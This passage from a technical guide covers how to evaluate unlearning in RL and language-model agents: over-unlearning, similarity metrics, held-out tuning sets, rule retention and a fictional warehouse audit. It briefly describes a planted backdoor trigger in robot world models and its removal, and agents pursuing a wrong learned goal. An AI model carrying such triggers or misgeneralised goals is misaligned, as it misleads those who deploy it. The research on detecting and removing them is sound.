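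A single average over all unseen environments can be uninformative, because an agent may do well in some and fail in others. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, generated a million combinations of goals, rules and objects for a grid world and held out 100,000 for testing. A separate test used other grid worlds, with different sizes and arrangements of rooms. After 20 practice episodes, agents trained in four-room grids earned an average return of 0.75 in a task that involves unlocking a door, compared with 0.03 for a random policy. In a task with a locked room, they earned only 0.01, compared with 0.00. In a test for over-unlearning, an agent that adapts during practice episodes might recover a damaged skill before the evaluator measures it, so the test should score the first episode as well.

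### Measuring distance from the forgotten environment

Unlearning can do far more damage in environments that resemble the forgotten one, as the near-copy experiment in the second section showed. An evaluator therefore needs a way to measure resemblance. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides the existing measures into those that compare the environments themselves and those that compare how agents perform in them.

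In this example, the forgotten environment is the three-by-three grid from the first section, with an obstacle in the centre. A near neighbour has a second obstacle in the middle of the bottom row. The best return is 7 in both, because the agent can still go up the left side and along the top.

The simplest measure is the share of cells that differ, which here is one in nine. Ye and colleagues use this kind of measure to score environment inference. An evaluator can also compare features, such as the number of obstacles or the length of the shortest route. The features in the agent's input matter most, since an agent cannot distinguish two layouts that give it the same input.

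Another approach compares transitions. The evaluator records n moves in the unseen environment, each with its state, action, next state and reward, and estimates how probable each would be in the forgotten one. The distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P(\sigma_t \mid D_u),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is a recorded move and $D_u$ is the recorded experience from the forgotten environment. In a grid where nothing happens by chance, each probability is 0 or 1. The two small layouts share six free cells besides the target, which gives 24 pairs of a cell and an action. Only two of these have different outcomes, namely the moves into the new obstacle from either side, so the distance is 2/24, or 0.08.

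These measures miss how much a small change in layout can affect an agent's score. Suppose an agent trained only in the forgotten layout has learned to go right, right, up, up. In the near neighbour it keeps walking into the new obstacle and loses 100 points in 20 moves. An agent trained only in the near neighbour goes up, up, right, right and earns the full 7 points in both layouts. If distance is the score an agent loses when moved to the other layout, it is large from the forgotten layout to the near neighbour and zero in the other direction. It also depends on chance, because the first agent could just as well have learned to go up first. The evaluator should therefore train several agents in each layout and measure the distance in both directions.

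Visús and colleagues consider this kind of comparison the best measure of similarity, but useless for choosing what to transfer, because it requires running the transfer first. That is less of a problem here, since the evaluator only needs to rank test environments, and training in small grids takes little compute. The agents do have to be specialists, because the original agent does well in all twenty training layouts, so its performance would hardly distinguish similar layouts from dissimilar ones.

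Visús and colleagues conclude that probably no single measure suits every purpose, and suggest combining several. For over-unlearning, a more direct measure might be the product of gradients from the churn formula in the second section, averaged over states from both environments, since it estimates how much an update in one changes the Q-values in the other. It is important to calculate the chosen measures before unlearning, because an evaluator who already knows which layouts the agent failed on could too easily decide that they were near neighbours.

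### Building a graded series

Consider a forgotten layout with 20 obstacles in a ten-by-ten grid. Moving one obstacle to an empty cell changes two cells, so an evaluator can build a series as follows:

1. Move 1, 2, 4 or 8 obstacles at random, and generate the same number of layouts at each level.
2. Add independent random layouts as the most distant group.
3. Discard layouts with enclosed cells and any that appear in the training set.
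4. Select layouts so that the shortest routes are about equally long in every group. Otherwise the distant layouts might simply be harder.
5. Record how far each layout is from the nearest retained environment as well, because a layout close to one may benefit from its protection.

Two independent layouts share four obstacles on average, so they differ in about 32 cells. Unrelated layouts therefore agree in about 68% of their cells, so this level of agreement does not indicate a strong resemblance.

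The original, unlearned and retrained agents then run in every layout, and the evaluator plots the change in return against distance. *RippleBench* (2025) ran a similar test on language models made to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. The original model answered accurately at every distance from the unlearned topic. Every unlearning method reduced accuracy near the topic, and accuracy recovered further away for nearly all of them, but the curves differed between methods. Earlier evaluations of the same methods with a broad test of general knowledge had found very little loss.

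The models did much worse on the exact questions they had to unlearn than on differently worded questions about the same topic. If agents behave similarly, the return will rise steeply between the forgotten layout and layouts that differ from it by one moved obstacle. The series should therefore include the forgotten environment itself, at distance zero.

### When a drop in a near neighbour is wanted

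Under the usual definition of forgetting, the unlearned agent should do as well in a near neighbour of the forgotten environment as an agent retrained without that environment. The retrained agent may do slightly worse in the neighbour than the original agent, because it never trained on the most relevant example. A drop in the unlearned agent's performance is therefore over-unlearning only if it is larger than the retrained agent's drop.

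The performance definition is harder to apply. Taken literally, it requires unchanged values even in a layout that differs from the forgotten one by a single obstacle, and a network can't achieve this if its input barely distinguishes the two. The owner may not want this either. Suppose a robot has to forget the third floor of an office building, and the fourth floor has almost the same plan. If one company occupies both floors and wants to keep the plan secret, the robot should fail on the fourth floor too, because anyone watching it there could work out the plan of the third. But if a different company rents the fourth floor and still uses the robot, failure there counts as damage.

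If a delivery robot has to unlearn a harmful behaviour, such as cutting across flower beds in one garden, it should presumably stop doing so in similar gardens too, without completing fewer deliveries there.

The owner should settle these questions before the test, for instance by listing the floors on which the robot may fail. The evaluator should report near neighbours separately, because an overall average could hide a loss on them.

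### Separate environments for tuning

The owner has to choose some settings for both unlearning methods, such as when to stop fine-tuning, how to weight the parts of the loss and how many rounds of poisoning to run. Ye and colleagues also set a poisoning level, the number of entries in the next state that the poisoner falsifies, which is normally three. The retained environments are a poor guide for these choices because the methods directly protect performance there. Comparing settings in unseen environments is better, but the winning agent's score there will then be too high, because the agent was selected for that score.

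Suppose an owner tries 20 settings, each of which actually lowers the return in unseen environments by 5 points. Each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, and the errors are independent. On average, the best of the 20 measurements is 1.87 standard errors, or 5.6 points, above the true value, so the best-scoring setting appears to raise the return by 0.6 points. The bias is smaller in practice, because all 20 agents run in the same environments and share part of the error. Measuring the chosen setting again in a fresh set of environments removes the bias.

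This requires four groups of environments:

| Group | Use during unlearning | Use in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | The method lowers or redirects what the agent learned here | Measures forgetting |
| Retained | The method samples states here to limit damage | Measures retained performance |
| Tuning | The owner compares settings here | None |
| Final test | None | Measures generalisation |

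The tuning and final-test groups should contain the same kinds of environment, including near neighbours at each distance, but share no layouts. In a ten-by-ten grid with 20 obstacles, there are about 1,560 ways to move a single obstacle, so there are enough of even the nearest neighbours to split between the two groups. If the owner changes a setting after seeing the final results, the final-test environments have been used for tuning, and the next version needs a new final-test group.

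Usaratniwart and colleagues kept their training, tuning and test environments separate. In each of four tasks, the simulated robots trained in only one environment, with normal physics. An automatic search adjusted the reward function to improve the robots' returns in 25 tuning environments, using only the scores from those environments. The search ran for up to 100 rounds of 60 candidates, so it compared as many as 6,000 trained agents on those scores. The final test used 100 independently sampled environments. In all four tasks, average returns in the test environments were higher than after ordinary training. For the one-legged Hopper, they rose from 622 to 1,674.

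The separation had one small gap, because the researchers decided how long to train a competing method after seeing its test performance level off. This is more likely to have helped the competitor than their own method, but they could have used a tuning set instead.

Independent test environments make a score more trustworthy, but they don't show what caused it. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from selecting the best of many trained agents rather than from better reward functions. The same problem can arise in unlearning. If an owner selects the best of 20 unlearned agents, the control, which receives extra training without forgetting, should also be the best of 20, selected in the same tuning environments.

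### Language-model agents

In a new maze, an agent usually has the same four actions and the same kind of input as before. A language-model agent that moves from an online shop to a household simulation needs different background knowledge, receives different observations and uses different commands. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how well training carries over between environments that differ in these ways.

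The experiments used five environments, each with many tasks. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft, ALFWorld simulates a household, and BabyAI is a grid world. Language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained in one environment at a time and tested in all five, with scores averaged over eight attempts per task. The table gives the larger model's scores, out of 100.

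| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

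Training in one environment raised the larger model's score there by 41 points on average, but raised its score in other environments by only 3.44. For the smaller model, the gains were 51 and 3.32 points. Gains carried over much better to new tasks in the same environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The average gain in unseen environments is small, but some individual effects are large, in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points, while training in BabyAI lowered it by 18.34. The conference version of the study, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls the transfer "unstable", which describes these results better than "weaker", the word used in the earlier version.

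Xi and colleagues attribute the gain to search skills. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, whereas the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details. They say the loss occurred because the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step, and then struggled to produce valid actions elsewhere. This second explanation is probably incomplete, because the smaller model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

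Transfer is also difficult to predict from a description of the environments. Xi and colleagues compare them on five properties, including whether they require world knowledge and whether they strictly reject invalid actions. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five, yet training the larger model in one raised its score in the other by only 2.5 to 5 points. WebShop and SearchQA differ on two, but training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop produced the largest gain in the table. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only about 2 points.

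Because of these differences, a score after unlearning cannot be interpreted without the score before it. Suppose the larger model trained in one environment, then unlearned it, and now scores 28.59 in WebShop. Its score has fallen by 18 points if that environment was SearchQA, because it lost useful transfer, but risen by 18 points if it was BabyAI, because it lost a harmful habit. Both results exactly match retraining, because a model retrained without its only training environment is the untrained model, which also scores 28.59. The loss would therefore not count as over-unlearning, and the gain would not show that unlearning had improved the model's general skills.

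Xi and colleagues also trained models in two environments in succession. This generally preserved performance in the first environment, but not necessarily in unseen ones. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.30 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.63 points higher than the reverse order. An agent retrained as a reference should therefore go through the remaining environments in the same order as the original, or the comparison will mix the effect of the missing environment with that of a new order.

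## Testing whether general rules survive

An agent can earn the same return in unseen environments before and after unlearning and still have stopped following one of its rules. To detect this, the evaluator has to list the rules that matter, such as going round obstacles, and count how often the agent follows each one in unseen environments. The retrained agent is again the natural reference, so retention is good if the unlearned agent follows every rule as often as the retrained agent does.

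General rules should also survive in environments similar to the forgotten one. Suppose the forgotten maze had a long wall across the middle. An agent retrained without that maze still goes round long walls, because it learned to do so in other mazes. The unlearned agent should do the same, even in a maze with nearly the same plan. An owner who wants a robot to fail on a secret floor may accept that it gets lost there, but presumably still wants it to avoid hitting people.

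An unlearned agent counts as hitting obstacles as often as retrained agents if its rate falls within their range. For example, if ten retrained agents hit between 1% and 3% of the obstacles they meet, an unlearned agent that hits 2.5% qualifies.

### How average return hides a lost rule

The return adds up all the rewards, so a gain in one place can cancel a loss in another. Under the small grid's rewards, an agent that reaches the target in 20 moves without a collision earns −19 + 10 = −9. An agent that takes 16 moves but hits one obstacle earns −5 − 14 + 10, which is also −9. This could happen if the original agent kept well away from obstacles and fine-tuning led it to take shorter but riskier routes.

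Forgetting a rule that rarely matters has little effect on the average return. Suppose 4% of unseen mazes contain a locked door, and an agent that has forgotten how to open one loses 50 points in each of those mazes. Its average return falls by 2 points, little more than the standard error in the earlier example with fifty environments, so the evaluator could easily dismiss the loss as noise.

Some rules don't affect the return. If the reward function has no penalty for crossing flower beds, a robot can start crossing them without losing any reward.

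Counting violations alone is no better, because an agent that stands still never hits anything. The evaluator needs the number of violations of each rule and either the return or the success rate.

### Turning a rule into a measurement

A rule has a condition and a required response. For obstacle avoidance, the condition might be that an obstacle occupies a neighbouring cell in the direction of the target, and the response is any move except into that cell. Call each occasion when the condition holds an encounter. Collisions per episode then have three factors:

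$$\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{episode}} = \frac{\text{steps}}{\text{episode}} \times \frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{step}} \times \frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{encounter}}.$$

Only the last factor measures how well the agent follows the rule. An agent that wanders for twice as long will have about twice as many collisions, even if it avoids obstacles as reliably as before. The total still matters to anyone who has to pay for the damage, so both the total and the last factor are worth reporting.

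Ye and colleagues found that collisions tripled after unlearning with both methods in their aircraft-landing task, where the agent has to avoid obstacles. They call for "extreme caution" in safety-critical uses. However, they don't specify, in the text or the chart's caption, whether the collisions happened in the forgotten environment or in the retained ones, and the meaning of the result depends on which it was.

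The step counts in the first section show how much it matters where the decremental method's collisions happened. Steps per landing rose by a factor of 3.4 in the forgotten environment but by only 13% in the retained ones. If the collisions happened in the forgotten environment, collisions per step fell slightly, and the agent hit more obstacles only because it flew for longer. If they happened in the retained environments, collisions per step rose by a factor of about 2.7, which would be serious over-unlearning.

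The forgotten environment seems more likely, because Ye and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent forgetting critical features of "the environment". Either way, the result is not a test of unseen environments.

An evaluator can test whether the agent still follows the rule of taking a short path by dividing the length of its route by the length of the shortest route. This ratio exists only for runs that reach the target, so the average can improve even when the agent gets worse. Suppose the original agent has a ratio of 1.2 in nine easy layouts and 2.0 in a hard one, so its average is 1.28. If unlearning leaves the easy routes unchanged but makes the agent fail the hard layout, the average drops to 1.2. The evaluator should therefore compare ratios only in layouts that the agent solves both before and after unlearning, and report the success rate separately.

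Some rules extend over several steps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, write such patterns as logical formulas. They study teams of agents that have to stop using a particular convention, such as one robot blocking a doorway so that another can pass. The formula is

$$\Diamond\,[\exists\, i \neq j : \text{Block}(i,\text{door}) \wedge \Diamond_{\le k}\, \text{Pass}(j,\text{door})].$$

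The formula is true if at some point (◇) one agent blocks the door and a different agent passes through within k steps. A small program, a finite automaton, reads the events of an episode in order and flags every match. The formula doesn't name specific agents, so the program also catches the convention when two robots swap roles. The same technique works for a rule that an agent should keep, for example by flagging every episode in which an agent reaches a locked door and does not fetch the key within 30 steps.

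### Pairs of environments

An unlearned agent may take longer routes because it no longer handles obstacles well or because it has become worse at finding targets in general. The evaluator can separate these explanations by building pairs of environments that differ only in whether the rule for handling obstacles is relevant.

In a three-by-three grid, the agent starts in the middle of the left column and the target is in the middle of the right column. In one version, an obstacle is in the centre, so the shortest route goes round it and takes four moves. In the other, the obstacle is out of the way in the middle of the top row, and the shortest route takes two moves. Moving the obstacle is better than removing it because both versions then contain the same number of obstacles, and the agent's input may include that number.

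Suppose the shortest route is four moves with the obstacle and two without it, and the original agent takes the shortest route in both cases. The unlearned agent takes nine moves with the obstacle and three without it, so it makes five extra moves in the first case and one in the second. The obstacle therefore accounts for four extra moves. If the same calculation gives one move for the retrained agent, unlearning accounts for the other three.

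The evaluator can place the same pair inside larger layouts at different distances from the forgotten environment. If the obstacle costs four extra moves in near layouts and none in distant ones, the agent still has the rule but fails to apply it in layouts that resemble the forgotten environment. The average alone, two extra moves across all layouts, would suggest mild damage everywhere.

### Rules that agree in training

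If the target is in the top right corner of every training maze, "go to the target" and "go to the top right corner" produce the same moves and return, so training cannot show which rule the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that even if every training label is correct, a system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give.

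Moving the target shows whether an agent learned to seek it or to go to its usual location. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment with agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they ignored it and navigated competently to the wrong place. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar test in a grid with lava, where the goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training but are in different places in the test environments.

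The evaluator should record how often the agent reaches the moved target and how often it goes to the old corner instead. An agent that goes to the old corner can still navigate but has the wrong goal, while one that reaches neither place may have lost the ability to navigate. The evaluator must also run the original agent on the same test, because it may already have been following the wrong rule before unlearning.

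Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, separated rules in this way on a large scale. They trained agents in randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, with three colours and four shapes giving twelve possible goals. An agent that always reaches red crosses could be looking for red things, for crosses, or for both, and each of these rules earns the full reward.

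To test whether general rules survive, the researchers put two objects at a time into the mazes, such as a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes, bringing the number of objects to 24 and the number of possible pairs to 276. Brown and Young count each pair as one environment, although the mazes vary. They ran 100 episodes per pair for each of 108 agents, 96 of which had trained on two goals, one after the other.

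The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Of all the features, the cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. An agent trained to reach black crosses would therefore probably prefer a red cross to a black ring, a preference nobody could infer from its training return.

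Unlearning could change such a preference without changing the return. Suppose an agent trained on red crosses chooses a black cross over a red ring in 80 of 100 episodes before unlearning and in 30 afterwards. It now relies mainly on colour, but it still finds every red cross. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of each figure is below 5 percentage points.

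Brown and Young trained agents in two stages. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second goal did not share the preferred feature. They did not study unlearning, but their result is another reason to keep the original order when retraining, because an agent's behaviour in unseen environments can depend on its whole training history.

### Removing a convention from a team

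Two recent methods try to remove one behaviour while preserving the skill around it. Wu and colleagues developed CARVE for cooperative teams. It works in four stages:

1. It replaces individual actions with plausible alternatives to estimate which agent's decisions, at which moments, make the unwanted convention more likely.
2. It selects changes to the weights that strongly affect the convention and have little effect on other behaviour.
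3. It trains the agents to imitate a "teacher" that favours actions with a high expected return and a low risk of the convention.
4. It tests whether the convention reappears in other contexts, and repeats the update if it does.

In Passage, a simulated task where robots must get through a narrow gap, one robot had learned to wait while another went first. The table shows how often this convention occurred in ordinary episodes and in the worst test context, along with the return.

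| Method | Ordinary episodes | Worst context | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 33.8% | 75.5% | 47.5 |
| Blocking forbidden actions at run time | 20.3% | 34.1% | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 24.8% | 36.5% | 103.1 |
| Fixed reward penalty | 21.7% | 37.3% | 128.1 |
| Adaptive penalty | 22.9% | 51.2% | 133.9 |
| MACPO | 21.3% | 40.6% | 143.5 |
| CARVE | 20.8% | 34.0% | 158.2 |

The return more than tripled under CARVE, which is strange for a method meant to make agents forget. One explanation is that the convention was wasteful, since a waiting robot makes no progress. Another is that the original team had not finished learning and benefited from more training, as CARVE's third stage trains for a higher return.

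Four other methods that continued training also more than doubled the return, with gains between 50% and 87% of CARVE's. These results don't show whether continued training itself raised the return, because the four methods also suppressed the convention, and those that suppressed it more in ordinary episodes generally had higher returns.

The number of updates is more informative. Across three tasks, 800 updates gave a 50.1% higher mean return than 200 updates and reduced the convention by a similar amount. Passage accounts for about 97% of that mean under the default settings, so extra training probably explains a substantial part of the rise. Removing the teacher lowered the mean return from 54.15 to 33.5, which was still almost twice the original teams' 17.2.

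None of the baselines used by Wu and colleagues controls for extra training. They could add this control by running CARVE with the same number of updates and the same teacher, but without the penalty on the convention. Their utility score cannot show the problem because it is capped at 1, so returns of 47.5, 103.1 and 158.2 all count as perfect retention.

Wu and colleagues also tested the team in held-out contexts, with three random seeds that vary the starting positions and other details. In the worst of these, the convention occurred in 34.3% of episodes, compared with 75.6% for the original team. This is good evidence that the forgetting carries over to new contexts. But they report only the convention's frequency there, so the test does not show whether the team's useful skills carry over too.

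Three other tasks show why both measures are necessary. In a cooking game, a warehouse and a food-collecting task, five of the methods removed the convention completely but earned a return of zero. CARVE also removed it completely, but kept the return at 109 out of 216 in the cooking game and close to or above the original level in the other two.

### Removing a trajectory from a language-model agent

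Shi and Wang's method, GiRPO, stops language-model agents from repeating particular sequences of actions. It builds on GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. GiRPO adds the unwanted sequence to the group as if the model had just produced it, with a reward slightly below the worst real attempt's. It calculates the average from the real attempts only, so the added sequence does not make them look better than they are.

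The table shows results for household tasks in ALFWorld and for the online shop WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent had to forget one sequence for each of 650 cleaning tasks. "Target tasks" are those with a sequence to forget, and "repeats" is the share of attempts that reproduced that sequence exactly.

| Setting | Model | Success, target tasks | Repeats | Success, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
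| ALFWorld | Original | 91.5% | 33.9% | 87.3% |
| ALFWorld | GRPO, no forgetting | 92.2% | 23.4% | 90.6% |
| ALFWorld | Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 76.6% |
| ALFWorld | GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 88.5% |
| WebShop | Original | 68.1% | 19.4% | 63.6% |
| WebShop | GRPO, no forgetting | 62.4% | 15.5% | 67.3% |
| WebShop | Gradient ascent | 54.5% | 6.2% | 48.8% |
| WebShop | GiRPO | 76.2% | 3.9% | 66.6% |

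GiRPO clearly forgets the sequences without the collapse that gradient ascent causes. The GRPO rows are an imperfect control for extra training, because GRPO trained only on the other tasks. GiRPO seems to have raised success on the other household tasks by 1.2 points compared with the original model, but lowered it by 2.1 points compared with the control. Extra training alone also reduced exact repeats from 33.9% to 23.4%, so about a third of GiRPO's reduction may come from extra training rather than its forgetting signal.

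None of these test tasks was new. GiRPO trains on both the target tasks and the other tasks, which together make up all 3,553 household tasks and all 1,000 shopping tasks in the experiments. The success rates therefore measure retained performance. Testing whether general rules survive would require new tasks, ideally including cleaning tasks that resemble the target ones.

Exact repetition is also a narrow measure of the behaviour. In Shi and Wang's example, the covert extra step is running a microwave. An agent that still ran the microwave but changed one other step would no longer count as repeating the sequence. When a language model judged the overall similarity of the sequences, the figure fell from 83.0% to 60.5% after GiRPO, so much of the old behaviour remained. A better measure for this example would be how often the agent runs a microwave in new tasks that don't require one.

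Shi and Wang also split the cleaning tasks by whether the forgotten sequence had succeeded. They report that success fell from 100% to 92.94% in the 595 tasks where it had succeeded, and rose from 0% to 40% in the 55 where it had failed. They attribute both changes to unlearning, but some change would have occurred anyway, because they sorted the tasks by the outcome of one attempt and the original model would not have had the same outcome every time. Rerunning the original model on each group would show how much unlearning contributed.

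### Lost or merely unused

An agent that walks into obstacles may have lost the rule to avoid them, or its network may still contain most of what it needs to follow the rule but not use it. The agent is equally unsafe in both cases, but a little fine-tuning may restore an unused rule, while the agent has to relearn a lost one.

One way to tell them apart is to measure how fast the agent relearns. The evaluator trains the unlearned agent in environments where the rule matters and counts the steps until it follows the rule reliably. A fresh agent with random weights does the same. If they need $T_u$ and $T_f$ steps, the saving is

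$$1 - \frac{T_u}{T_f}.$$

Suppose the fresh agent needs 40,000 steps and the unlearned agent needs 4,000, which is 36,000 fewer (90%). The rule doesn't account for all of this difference, because the unlearned agent also knows how to move about and find targets. Comparing the fresh agent with a third agent, trained only in mazes without obstacles, shows how much this general experience helps. If the third agent needs 25,000 steps, general experience accounts for 15,000 steps of the difference, and the other 21,000 suggest that the unlearned agent kept something specific to obstacles. Relearning and the final test must use separate environments.

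Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Brown and Young found that existing preferences can inhibit new ones, so an agent with a long training history may learn more slowly than a fresh one for reasons unrelated to the rule.

The other approach is to examine the agent's components separately. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, did this with agents that have a world model and an actor. The world model predicts what will happen next, including rewards and the end of an episode. The actor chooses the actions, and learns from sequences that the world model generates. The agents learned four small grid-world tasks in succession, which is ordinary continual learning rather than unlearning. They kept all their earlier experience in storage, so the world model continued to train on old tasks.

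In all three runs, the agent lost the ability to do a task that requires finding a way through gaps in walls. It had scored at least 0.6 on this task before moving on, but ended with scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. The actor had lost the behaviour, but the world model still held the information needed to distinguish successful steps from unrewarded ones. Nijjer measured this by subtracting the model's average predicted reward at unrewarded steps from its average at successful ones. At the end of training, this difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value just after the agent had learned the task. The world model's predictions of when episodes end also remained accurate.

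A recovery experiment supported this. Nijjer froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined sequences, with no new experience. The actor recovered in all three runs, after 2,000 to 7,500 updates, when it imitated the best quarter of its own imagined attempts. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the same imagined data, it did not recover reliably in any run, even after 20,000 updates.

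The outcome of a relearning test can therefore depend on the training method. Someone who had tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Both attempts started from the actor that had lost the task. A fresh actor might have learned the task just as quickly with the same world model, so the experiment does not show that the old actor retained anything.

The grid-world agent of Ye and colleagues has no world model, but a similar test is possible. The evaluator could freeze all but the last layer of the network, which has only 132 adjustable weights, and retrain that layer on a few layouts with obstacles. If the agent quickly relearns to avoid obstacles, the earlier layers still provide the necessary information. As a control, the evaluator must do the same with a network that has random weights, because the agent's ten inputs may already reveal where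 the obstacles are.

### An audit in three layers

Damage that doesn't show up in single predictions can still ruin a whole task. He and Zhang (2026), in *ADE*, tested for this at three levels. They planted a "backdoor" in the world models of simulated robots, so that each model predicts that the robot's velocity will reverse when a certain extreme sensor reading coincides with a certain action. Their unlearning method, ADE, stores summary statistics during training, subtracts the contribution of the data to be forgotten, and calculates new weights directly, without further training.

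The first layer of the audit compares the model's single-step predictions with those of a model trained only on clean data. The second measures the error after the model has predicted 50 steps in a row. The third tests whether the model is still useful for control. It checks how well the model ranks possible plans, whether the trigger still works, and what return a controller trained inside the model earns under normal conditions. The table gives averages over three runs for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

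| Model | Single-step deviation | 50-step error, clean data | Plan ranking | Trigger works | Normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0 | 0.238 | 0.67 | 0% | 34.02 |
| Original | 6.17 | 0.228 | 0.45 | 100% | 34.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.63 | 0.238 | 0.44 | 100% | 33.05 |
| Fine-tuned, one pass | 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.27 | 0% | 11.71 |
| Fine-tuned, five passes | 0.14 | 0.182 | 0.37 | 0% | 24.44 |
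| ADE | 0.10 | 0.239 | 0.61 | 0% | 36.33 |

One pass of fine-tuning on the clean data removed the trigger and brought the model's single-step predictions close to those of the clean model. Its 50-step error was lower than the clean model's, but its return fell to about a third of the clean model's. An evaluator who stopped after two layers of testing would therefore have approved a model that was nearly useless for control. Testing only the return would also have been misleading, because the original model and the one after gradient ascent both earned normal returns with the backdoor fully intact.

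ADE did well at all three levels, though the comparison favours it somewhat. He and Zhang chose the competing methods' settings by single-step deviation and kept those settings for the other two levels. Fine-tuning with settings chosen for control might have lost less of the return.

All three layers test the model on the same simulated robot that supplied its training data. To check whether a maze agent's general rules survive, the evaluator would have to apply the layers in unseen layouts, first to single decisions beside an obstacle, then to complete routes, and finally to how often the agent reaches the target.

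## A worked evaluation, from request to verdict

The following case is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative. A company runs delivery robots in warehouses, each a ten-by-ten grid with 20 obstacles. One agent controls all the robots. It was trained in 20 of the warehouse layouts, and its input includes the position of every obstacle. An episode is one delivery, which succeeds if the robot reaches the target within 40 moves, about twice as many as the original agent usually needs.

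### The request and the definition

The owner of Warehouse 7 ends its contract and asks the company to make the agent forget the building, so that nobody can work out the floor plan by watching a robot there. This calls for the performance definition of forgetting. The two sides agree to count Warehouse 7 as forgotten if the agent succeeds in at most 30% of episodes there, down from the original agent's 96%. Retraining would not meet this threshold, because agents that never trained in Warehouse 7 still succeed in 90% of episodes there. The company therefore chooses the decremental method.

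Other customers still use the robots in buildings that closely resemble Warehouse 7. The company decides before unlearning that failure in those buildings counts as damage.

### Reference agents and environments

In every other layout, the unlearned agent should do about as well as a retrained one. The company retrains ten agents for this comparison. It also runs a random policy, which succeeds in 2% of episodes, and a control agent that gets the same amount of extra training without any forgetting.

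Warehouse 7 is the forgotten environment, and the other 19 training layouts are the retained ones. A generator supplies 100 layouts for tuning and 200 for the final test, none of them in the training set. Twenty of the test layouts are near neighbours of Warehouse 7, differing from it by one or two moved obstacles. The company has to build these deliberately, since 200 random layouts would almost certainly include none.

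The company also has to keep the final layouts sealed until it has settled on its analysis. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) did this when comparing grid-world agents in *Memory or a Clock?*. He built a set of 64 new maps without running any agent on them, and opened it only after committing the analysis code. The software blocks reopening the set with a different analysis.

### How much loss is acceptable

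No finite test can prove that an agent has lost nothing, so the company has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it can accept. Staff have to complete every failed delivery, and they can handle 14 failures in 100 deliveries. Retrained agents fail in 9, so the margin is 5 percentage points. The company applies this margin to all unseen layouts together and to the near neighbours separately, and the agent has to pass both tests.

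The most detailed advice on margins comes from medicine, where a trial often has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, and its consultation period has closed. It requires researchers to fix the margin in advance and, in trials of this kind, to justify it by how much loss would be clinically acceptable. They should not choose a margin just because an affordable trial could meet it. The warehouse company would make that mistake if it allowed a 15-point loss in near neighbours because it had only 20 of them.

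Another common rule is to preserve half of the established treatment's benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes an example. By a cautious estimate, an older clot-dissolving drug reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.1 percentage points, so a trial of a new one had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than the older drug's. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies a similar rule to image generators.

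The half-benefit rule would be far too lenient for the warehouse robots. Retrained agents beat the random policy by 89 points, so the rule would allow a loss of 44.5 points. EMA warns against this reasoning, since a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

The two regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. FDA guidance allows it if the new drug has shown an important advantage, such as better safety. The EMA draft doesn't allow it for advantages that researchers only assume when planning the trial, and leaves weighing the benefits until after the results. The stricter rule suits unlearning better, because unlearning's main practical advantage is that it saves computation, and the people who benefit from that are usually not the ones who have to deal with a failed delivery.

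### The non-inferiority test

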